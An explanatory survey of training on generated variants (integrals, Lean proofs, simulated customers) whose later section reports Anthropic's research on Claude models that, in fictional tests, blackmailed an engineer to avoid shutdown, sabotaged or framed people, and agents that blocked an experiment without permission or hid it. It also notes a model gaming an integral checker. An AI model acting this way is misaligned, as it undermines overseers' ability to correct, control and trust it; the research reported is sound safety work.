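C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)).

Here 1 − ρ is the chance that chains leading out of an entity spread through much of the network, and the chance is the same for chains leading into it. A pair needs widely spreading chains out of its first entity and into its second. The ceiling C is 34% for λ = 1.5, 63% for λ = 2 (where ρ is 0.203) and 88% for λ = 3, so the method works better on documents that connect their subjects more densely. Further writing cannot supply the remaining relations, just as more variants could not replace more customers in the waiting-time example.

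In the same model, some relations lie on many chains and appear in generated texts early, while others appear very late, which may be why the gains follow a logarithm. Suppose the deducible relations fall into three equal groups, and a relation's chance of appearing in any given text is 1 in 10 in the first group, 1 in 100 in the second, and 1 in 1,000 in the third. After 10 texts the learner has seen 25% of all the relations, after 100 texts 58%, and after 1,000 texts 88%. Each tenfold increase in texts adds about 30 points until the learner has seen most of the rarest group.

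Yang and colleagues' formula adds up many such groups and fits their measured scores closely, though a sum with so many adjustable parts can fit almost any smooth rising curve. The predicted plateau is plausible, but the measured scores had not yet levelled off at 455 million tokens.

The generator in this model never makes anything up, but a language model can. EntiGraph includes the source document in every prompt to discourage invention, but neither of its steps checks the result. The harm depends on whether the mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose 200 generated texts mention the shop's 30-day limit for returns. If ten of them give a wrong number at random, the other 190 still give the correct one. But if the policy is unclear about when the 30 days begin, and the generator always assumes the date of purchase when the shop means the date of delivery, all 200 texts contain the same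 wrong rule. This consistent misreading is a bias, like d in the waiting-time formula.

Yang and colleagues scored summaries by checking them claim by claim. The same check could in principle screen the training texts, but it would miss the error if the checker misread the policy in the same way.

EntiGraph also relies on a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write its text, so its results may not carry over when the only suitable generator is the model being trained. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, reports that a model can improve its own pretraining by generating text from a fixed supply of human data, without learning from an existing instruction-tuned model. This is encouraging, but it concerns general ability rather than learning the contents of a few documents.

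### Easier versions of an integral

Unlike a document, a hard problem doesn't contain its own answer, so rewriting it in a thousand ways would not teach the model how to solve it. The model can try to solve it by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each attempt and training makes the successful ones more likely, but this works only if some attempts succeed.

GRPO, the algorithm that Ge and colleagues' models had trained with, shows the difficulty clearly. It makes a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each one by

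(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, this happens 92% of the time. On a problem that the model solves half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all successes or all failures.

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, have the model write the easier problems itself. They collected 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve but Llama 3.2 3B could not, roughly half from university courses and half written by GPT-4o. They set aside 100 for testing and turned each of the other ten into a tree of about 500 variants, in which every problem was supposed to be simpler than its parent. These are the results for Llama on the test integrals:

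| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 1% |
| None, best of ten attempts | 2% |
| The ten original integrals | at most 3%, then 0% |
| About 5,000 variants of them | 82% |

The improvement is very large, and copying doesn't explain it, since only five of the 5,000 variants exactly matched a test problem. The baseline trained only on real problems used the same settings but collapsed within 30 training steps. The starting score was very low partly because the test contains only integrals that the untrained model was known to fail.

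The baseline shows that the model needed easier problems than the original ten, but not that these had to be variants of the ten. Five thousand ordinary textbook integrals might have worked just as well. Maddukuri and colleagues made a similar comparison for robots and found that general simulation accounted for most of the robots' improvement.

When Simonds and Yoshiyama simply asked the model for easier versions of a problem, it kept repeating itself. To get more variety, they had it list possible changes, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator, and suggested three to five of them at random in each prompt. They also asked for ten variants at a time, varied the randomness of the output, and told the model to think like Euler or Gauss.

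The difficulty of the variants was harder to control. About 8% were effectively unsolvable, and many more were harder than their parents. The paper's example illustrates this, apparently by accident. It begins with the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1). The denominator is (x² + 1)², so the fraction simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), a standard integral. The first "easier" variant is x²/(x⁴ + 1), which is considerably harder, and the next is 1/(x² + 1), the original problem again. Such mistakes waste computation but do little other harm, because the model doesn't learn a wrong answer from a problem it never solves.

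They then trained a stronger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 9,000 variants of past qualifying papers for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Its score on the 2025 paper rose from 50% to 73%, averaged over three runs. Here they compared it only with the untrained model, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variants rather than from practising on the past papers themselves.

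### Training for a single problem

In *test-time reinforcement learning*, the system practises for a target problem after receiving it. Simonds and Yoshiyama used this on the questions their model still got wrong. For each one, they generated about 800 variants and trained the model for 100 steps, then restored the original model before the next question. The model solved three or four more of the 20 questions this way, which raised its score to 90%.

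They counted a question as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point during the training. That is reasonable when a program can recognise a correct answer, but the resulting score isn't comparable with a student's single attempt or with the 80% that OpenAI's o1 scored without a checker. Test-time training also did better than giving the trained model 100 attempts at each question without further practice, which is a fairer comparison. The benefit depended on earlier training, since the model that hadn't practised on the past papers solved none of the extra questions when they applied the same procedure to it.

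The best-known use of the idea is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Its main training uses millions of problems that another program translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it generates millions of related problems and learns from them.

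Suppose the target is to prove that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. A useful variant might be to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6. This is true because n³ − n is the product of three consecutive numbers, (n − 1)n(n + 1), one of which must be divisible by 3 and at least one by 2. The same product is a factor of n⁵ − n, so solving the variant completes much of the original proof. The system tries to prove many variants, Lean checks the attempts, and the network trains on the proofs that pass. The system then tries the target again, now that the network is better at choosing which steps to try.

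At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, after days of computation. AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems and reached silver-medal standard, as Google DeepMind (2024) announced.

A supplement by Hubert and colleagues breaks down the results on two sets of past competition problems, from the Olympiad and from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. The times are per problem, measured on TPUs, Google's AI chips:

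| Problems | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | Test-time training, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| Olympiad combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Olympiad number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
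| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

Test-time training gave the best result in every subject except geometry. The geometry figure for the longer search may be a misprint, because it is nine times the figure for the shorter search and identical to the one for number theory.

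The comparison isn't equal, because test-time training used 50 or 500 TPU-days, which is 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as the 12 TPU-hour search. Longer searches might have solved some of the same problems. The first two columns, which differ in computation by a factor of 360, give a rough idea of how many. In Olympiad algebra, the extra computation added 8 points, or about 3 for each tenfold increase. At the same rate, another hundredfold increase would have added 6 or 7 points, while test-time training added 15. In Putnam linear algebra, the longer search added almost nothing and test-time training added 11 points.

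The comparison instead favours search in Olympiad number theory. Search had been gaining about 9 points per tenfold increase, so the same calculation predicts 18 more points from search alone, compared with the 9 that test-time training added. This probably overestimates search, because the easiest problems are solved first and later gains tend to shrink. On balance, the table suggests that practising on variants helps where search has stalled, but measuring how much it helps would require a search with the same budget.

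The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) reports a closer comparison, though without numbers. Aristotle is another system that writes proofs in Lean, and it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. Between rounds of attempts, it retrains on records of its own searches. The team found that the retrained model solved difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget. It is unclear whether that budget included the compute used for retraining.

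Aristotle gets its practice problems from a draft proof. A language model writes an informal proof of the target, breaks it into short lemmas (intermediate results) and translates them into Lean. The system then works on the lemmas and the target together. A lemma from a sensible draft has a good chance of being useful, whereas a random variation of the target may not help. During its main training, Aristotle also uses a form of hindsight relabelling, storing the proof of an intermediate statement as though that statement had been the goal.

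### What the checker guarantees

The model learns false claims in the generated texts about the returns policy because nothing distinguishes them from true ones. In Lean, a false variant only wastes time. If the system generates the claim that n⁵ − n is always divisible by 60, which fails for n = 2, it will never find a proof that passes Lean's check. Many systems also learn from false variants by proving their negations. AlphaProof used half of its attempts in main training to try to disprove statements, and Aristotle's search can switch to the negation of whatever it is trying to prove.

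*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the arrangement as a division of labour in which AI explores and Lean confirms. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the person who posed the problem meant. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a careless translation uses them for a problem about differences, the formal statement may be false or trivial, and proving a trivial statement would not establish anything about the original problem.

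A bad translation of a practice variant is usually harmless. The system works on a different problem from the one intended, but a valid proof of that problem is still a valid example of reasoning. For example, the lemmas in *Aristotle* improved its results even though they contained translation errors and its drafts usually had gaps. The same mistake in the target problem would be serious, so someone has to read that one statement carefully, which is far less work than checking millions of proofs.

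Weaker checkers can accept wrong answers. Simonds and Yoshiyama tested a proposed answer to an integral on five short intervals chosen at random. On each, they compared the change in the answer with a numerical estimate of the area under the curve and accepted differences of up to 1%, so an answer that was half a per cent too large everywhere would pass. Early in the project, their model also got past the checker by returning the original integral unevaluated, and they added filters to reject such answers. For the final Integration Bee results, they compared the answers with the official solutions.

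Even a perfect checker eliminates only wrong labels, and a correctly labeled variant can still be irrelevant. A system preparing for the divisibility problem could prove ten thousand true statements about triangles, and all of them would pass. Checking also changes how often each kind of problem appears in training, because the system learns only from the problems it solves, which are mostly the easier ones. AlphaProof partly compensates for this during test-time training by doubling the search effort on a problem after each failure, so harder variants eventually get a serious attempt.

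The results for combinatorics show how much these other gaps can matter. Lean checks combinatorics proofs as strictly as algebra proofs, and AlphaProof could generate any number of variants. Yet after 500 TPU-days per problem, it had solved only a fifth of the Olympiad combinatorics problems, compared with almost three-quarters of the algebra problems. Part of this difference existed before any test-time training, so the variants may not be the cause. But training on them did not eliminate the difference, and AlphaProof could not learn from proof checking which combinatorics problems were worth practising.

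## Practising with simulated users

Lean can check a proof by itself, but practising a conversation requires another person's replies. The refund log doesn't show how Maria Lopez would have answered a question she wasn't asked, so a simulated user supplies her answers. The simulated user is usually a language model, like the ones that simulate tools and websites, but a customer's reply is harder to predict than a database's.

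### Turning one conversation into many

A language model first reads the log and summarises what the customer wanted, such as "to get £40 back for a returned order". A second model plays a customer with this aim and talks to the agent until the customer ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a length limit. The agent isn't given the summary, so it has to find out what the customer wants. Judge models, which are given the summary, score the whole conversation. The program runs several conversations from the same start and trains the agent on their scores with an algorithm such as GRPO.

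Scoring the whole exchange matters for the refund agent because asking for the order number is a small nuisance at the time and helps only later, when the money goes to the right person.

The method keeps the customer's aim from the real episode, and sometimes her opening message too. Everything after that is invented and depends partly on what the agent says. The range of nearby scenarios therefore changes as the agent learns, and training can lead the simulated customer into conversations unlike any in the logs.

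### An experiment that changed only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested their trained assistants with real people, whereas most studies of simulated users test the assistant with more simulated users. They trained copies of one assistant with the same judges and algorithm, varying only the simulator. The seeds came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and OpenAI's models.

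They built four simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B:

- The first was simply told to role-play a user with a given aim. Its instructions already asked it to be vague, make mistakes and minimise effort.
- The second did the same but began with the real user's opening message.
- The third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes frequent typing errors.
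- The fourth began with the real opening message too, but Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned it to predict what WildChat users wrote next. *Flipping the Dialogue*, discussed below, introduced this kind of simulator.

In the human test, 283 people recruited online each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked on it for at least five turns. At every turn, two anonymous assistants answered side by side, the participant picked the better answer, and the conversation continued from there. Ties counted as half a win.

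| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People liked an assistant that had practised in about 100,000 conversations with a role-playing model no better than the original. Practice with the fine-tuned simulator gave a modest but fairly clear improvement. Participants often described this second assistant as more personal and more aware of context, though some found it too long-winded.

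The human test left out the two intermediate simulators, so it compared only the best and the weakest. Those two differ in both their opening messages and their fine-tuning. WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat, helps separate these effects. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and a different set of judges scores the reply against a checklist of about 11 points.

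| Training | Checklist points met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a real opening and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play is 7.9 points, and real opening messages alone account for 3.0 of them, so some of the difference people noticed may have come from the openings. Using real openings is by far the easiest of these improvements, since anyone with logs already has them.

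Replacing the role-playing model behind the persona simulator with the newer and larger Qwen3-32B raised the checklist score from 57.7% to 59.2%, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave scores of 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, and only the increase from 14 to 32 billion was clearly more than noise. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write.

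The benefit also depended on the task. The fine-tuned simulator beat basic role-play by 12.9 points on creative writing and 10.2 on editing, but the two did not differ significantly on mathematics or coding. Mathematics and coding tasks usually have a right answer, so the result depends more on the assistant's ability to find it than on how it handles the user. The human test used only writing tasks, where the choice of simulator matters most, so its 58% shouldn't be expected on other kinds of task.

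All of these results come from a very small assistant, with 3 billion parameters. The WildBench ranking was the same for one with 1.5 billion, which makes a lucky training run a less likely explanation. Suh and colleagues tested nothing larger than the 3-billion-parameter model, and a large commercial assistant may already have the conversational skills that the small one learned.

### The baseline without a simulator

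The last row of the WildBench table is the real-only baseline, which used no simulation. Suh and colleagues cut each real conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the assistant write the next reply, and trained it on the judges' scores for that reply. When directly compared with the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator, the baseline assistant won 49.3% of the time, give or take 2.8 points.

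WildBench favours the baseline because it tests single replies to fixed conversations, which is what the baseline had practised. In longer exchanges with five different simulators, the simulator-trained assistant scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher out of 100. That suggests a small benefit from practising whole conversations, but human evaluators didn't compare the two assistants. The human test shows that a better simulator produces a better assistant, but not that simulation adds anything to training directly on the same real conversations.

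### Testing with a different simulator

Testing with humans is slow and expensive. It is much cheaper to test the trained assistant with a simulator that wasn't used in its training. Suh and colleagues did this with all their assistants and scored the conversations out of 100. The last column shows the scores with a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations with other assistants.

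| Assistant's training | Tested with basic role-play | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator | Tested with the second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with a real opening | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with a real opening and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because some simulators produce higher scores than others. All four trained assistants look equally good with the basic role-player as the partner, but the best and worst differ by almost 10 points with the fine-tuned partners. Suh and colleagues also compared the assistant trained on role-play with real openings to the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator. The gap between them widened with each turn against a fine-tuned partner but stayed constant against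 a role-playing one.

The second simulator needs to be a different kind. With the persona simulator, the worst of the trained assistants scored only 5 points below the best, so a test with another role-playing model would have missed about half the problem.

This check ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but it greatly exaggerated the benefit of role-play. The assistant trained on basic role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with the fine-tuned simulators, yet people saw no difference between them. One likely reason is that the scores came from the same kind of judge as in training, so an assistant that had learned to score well with that judge would do so with any partner. A poor result with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore a useful warning, but a good one doesn't show that the assistant will do well with people.

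### How simulated users differ from real ones

Suh and colleagues say role-play fails because simulated users are too cooperative and predictable. In the shop, a role-playing model might open with "Hi! I'm Maria Lopez, my order number is 48213, and I'd like a £40 refund, please." The agent can then find the right customer at once, so it could rehearse thousands of such conversations without ever needing to ask which Maria Lopez it was talking to.

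In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They had 451 people play the customer and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while the GPT-4o simulator wrote full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns and the simulator took three.

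For each habit, they scored the match as

100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates).

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of 100 × 30.6/64.3, or 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of the people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 7. Zhou and colleagues averaged such scores within four groups (style, the release of information, clarification and reactions to errors). Their User-Sim Index is the average of the four group scores and two others, one for how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users matched those with people, and one for how closely the two kinds of users matched in their ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

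These differences made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The people were paid to follow a script and had no refund at stake, so real customers may be even less patient.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared the whole range of real and simulated users' behaviour, instead of average habits, in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. A simulator could match the average length of real messages and still produce no users who write three words or three paragraphs. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how real and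 simulated users were distributed across the clusters. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

| Users compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (fine-tuned on WildChat) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

On coding, even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as other real users were, and on writing they were about twenty times as far. In the coding conversations, Gemini rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users, and it invented users who filled their messages with thanks and greetings. UserLM-8b's figures may overstate its realism, because its training data overlapped with the test data.

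In both studies, a more capable model wasn't necessarily a more realistic simulated user. In Mehri and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama came closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter one on both tasks.

### Personas, mixtures and purpose-built simulators

Telling the model to behave less like an assistant can make some of its behaviour more human and some less so. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% found in people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% in people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message compared with 12.8 for real users. After every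 change of prompt, a classifier could still rank a simulated session as more artificial than a real one at least 85% of the time.

Personas worked slightly better than role-play with a real opening in Suh and colleagues' experiment, raising the checklist score by 1.1 points. But in a direct comparison, the persona-trained assistant won only 51.0% of the time, which could be chance.

Mixing simulators brings a small, more consistent gain if the simulators behave differently from each other. Mehri and colleagues chose one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from real users on coding (0.246 to 0.226) and writing (0.466 to 0.459). These reductions close 9% and 2% of the gap to the divergence found among real users themselves. The most successful pair closed 11%, while pairing two similar simulators increased the divergence.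 Mehri and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the mixtures, so it isn't known whether even these small gains would improve an assistant's performance with real users.

Fine-tuning simulators on real messages has the best evidence, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and 4-billion-parameter simulators. The untrained assistant met 28.8% of the WildBench checklist. Practice with a prompted simulator raised this to 39.8%, and practice with a fine-tuned one raised it to 40.6%. Both simulators started from real opening messages. This 0.8-point advantage for fine-tuning compares with 5.1 points for Suh and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear because the two groups used different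 models and scored the conversations differently. Naous and colleagues didn't test their assistants on people.

UserRL may be an exception to the failure of role-play. It trains agents with language models playing the users, and according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), tests with people confirmed its gains.

Fine-tuned simulators are also less useful outside the kind of conversation they learned from. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM-8b, reported that assistants did worse with it than with role-playing models, and presented this as a sign of realism. On τ-bench, however, UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most general-purpose models. Its messages contained almost twice as many order numbers and similar details as people's did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Agents succeeded less often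 with it than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its trouble following a long script, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a simulated user is realistic.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, try to build a simulator that is realistic and can also follow a task. They trained it on human conversations, on users' own accounts of why they wrote each message, and on 13 awkward user habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. In eight environments, agents that practised with it did better than agents that practised with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators. This is the same cross-simulator check that ranked Suh and colleagues' assistants correctly but overstated how much one of them had improved.

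A shop with one log can't train its own simulator. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on nearly 270,000 conversations. The shop could borrow a simulator and keep the simulated part short to limit the damage from its errors. Suh and colleagues propose starting from any point in a real conversation and inventing only the next few turns, like the short branches that Janner and colleagues used for robots. So far, though, Suh and colleagues have kept only the opening message of the real conversation. Very short branches can hide the benefit of a question that helps only much later. The refund agent needs only the customer's answer and the payment that follows, so it would be enough to simulate two turns from the moment the search returned two customers.

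## Training a model's conduct on variants of an observed failure

The simple fix for the refund agent's mistake is to ask when a search returns two customers. But the mistake may come from a wider habit of acting on guesses. An agent with that habit would also guess which of two orders a customer meant, or which of two addresses was current. Training on a thousand variants with two Maria Lopezes could stop the wrong payments without changing the habit.

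*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure that its Claude models showed in a fictional test. Claude worked as an agent with a goal and access to a company's email, and learned that the company was about to shut it down. In some runs it blackmailed the engineer responsible. Two related tests gave it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The starting episode was therefore invented, and nobody knows how often Claude would have behaved this way with real users.

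Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that in situations this training didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from dramatic stories in its original training text. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which fits that explanation.

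### Near variants and distant ones

The researchers first tried training the model on scenarios like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. The researchers kept about 10,000 runs in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on those. The misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

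Next they changed the responses by giving the assistant an extra instruction while generating the examples, for instance to think carefully about its role and work openly within the rules. They removed the instruction before training, much as Ge and colleagues removed their hints. The assistant still turned down the unethical option, but it now spent more of its response explaining why. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%.

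A third dataset did not resemble the test. In it, the user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences act more often without human approval. The assistant discusses what went wrong in an earlier incident and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

| Added training | Tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
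|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near variants, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near variants, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near variants, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice lowered the test score as much as training on the largest set of near variants, with 1/28 as much text. In a broader automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall result of the models compared, while training on near variants had not reduced misconduct.

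Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near variants, and it almost never used blackmail in the test. In situations far from those variants, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Why a better score can hide the same fault

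At least two rules fit the near variants perfectly: "don't harm people to reach a goal" and "resist the temptation when a story contains a threat, a secret and an opportunity". A model that learned either rule would also pass the test, which has the same plot, so only the audit can show which one it learned. The variants change the company, the goal and the temptation, but, as with the impatient customers, generating more of them won't add the kinds of situation that the seed lacks.

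Reasons should favour the first rule, since an objection to falsifying records also applies when no shutdown is threatened. But they evidently don't guarantee that a model learns that rule, because the model trained on advice still did better in the audit than the models trained on near variants.

Training on near variants also makes the test worse at detecting the general fault. Suppose a model with the fault misbehaves in 22% of test runs. The chance that it behaves well in twenty runs in a row is less than 1%, so a clean result is good evidence that the fault has gone. If training on near variants lowers the rate in the test to 1% and changes nothing elsewhere, that chance rises to 82%, and the developer can no longer distinguish the faulty model from a sound one. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky for that reason.

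They accept it for narrow problems, such as one specific trick for getting round a model's refusals. There may then be no wider habit to correct, and variants of the trick cover most of what the developer needs to prevent. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) found that a classifier trained on generated variants of single examples also caught altered versions of a narrow, recognisable pattern.

### What made the advice work

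Distance from the test can't be the whole explanation. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no added training. When they instead left out an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error.

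Kutasov and colleagues describe no similar rewriting for the near variants, so the two datasets differ in how carefully the responses were written as well as in the situations. Near variants with rewritten responses might also have worked with far less text. The results show that a small set of distant, carefully written examples can beat a large set of near ones, but distance may not account for the twenty-eightfold reduction in text.

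Another experiment changed the situations but kept the users' requests the same. Anthropic's reinforcement learning for safety used mostly plain chats in which a user asks for something harmful. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and longer, more varied operator instructions to some of these chats. Although the tools were never useful for the request, the model improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, by a small but significant amount.

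Adding an irrelevant tool to training examples works on the same principle as changing the name on the refund request. If every example of good conduct comes from a chat without tools, a model can learn to behave well only in such chats, and the added tool breaks that association. But the experiment changed the tools and the operators' instructions at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

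A developer's study of its own models has limits that more experiments of the same kind won't remove. Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the audit, and ran most of the experiments on its own small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere, and that other companies' models may respond differently. The tests and the audit use constructed situations, so none of these figures measures transfer to real use.

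Later work shows that a model can do well on one family of scenarios and still fail in another. Anthropic has applied these methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. They told the team each time, unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro, which interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by trying them on Opus 4.5, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

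### Explaining the principle before showing examples

Advice still demonstrates good conduct, whereas a more distant kind of training material describes it in ordinary documents, such as blog posts, reports and stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

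*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on open models. Its method, MSM, adds a stage between general training and training on demonstrations. In this stage, the model reads generated documents about its "spec", a description of how it should behave and why.

In a toy experiment, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were first trained on different documents about a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preference by affordability, and the other's explained it by a liking for American things. Both copies then learned the cheese preferences from the same chats. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats fitted both explanations, just as the refund log fits several rules, and the documents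 determined which one each copy learned.

Li and colleagues then used a test of the same type as Anthropic's, in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced. These are the misconduct rates:

| Model | Before this training | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Models that had read the documents needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many demonstrations to reach the same rate. But with the largest number of demonstrations, Qwen3's rate came close to zero without any documents, provided the demonstrations included written reasoning.

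The content of the spec also mattered. After training on a spec with five bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the rules cut this to 2%, while adding a similar length of more detailed rules cut it to 12%.

The training was very different from the test in form, since the demonstrations were short conversations without tools, but it was closer in subject. The spec discusses why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and in the test the agent faces the threat of replacement. The result therefore shows that a model can apply a principle learned from documents and conversations when it works as an agent, but not that general good character would have been enough.

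### How far the lesson travels

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the main result but found it easier to undo than it first appeared. They measured 3% misconduct in the released Qwen2.5 model and 6% in one they trained themselves. They then replaced some of the demonstrations with examples of the opposite behaviour. With 2% replaced, misconduct rose to 31%, compared with 65% in a model that had not read the documents, so the documents gave some protection. With 20% replaced, it reached 67%, the same as before any of this training.

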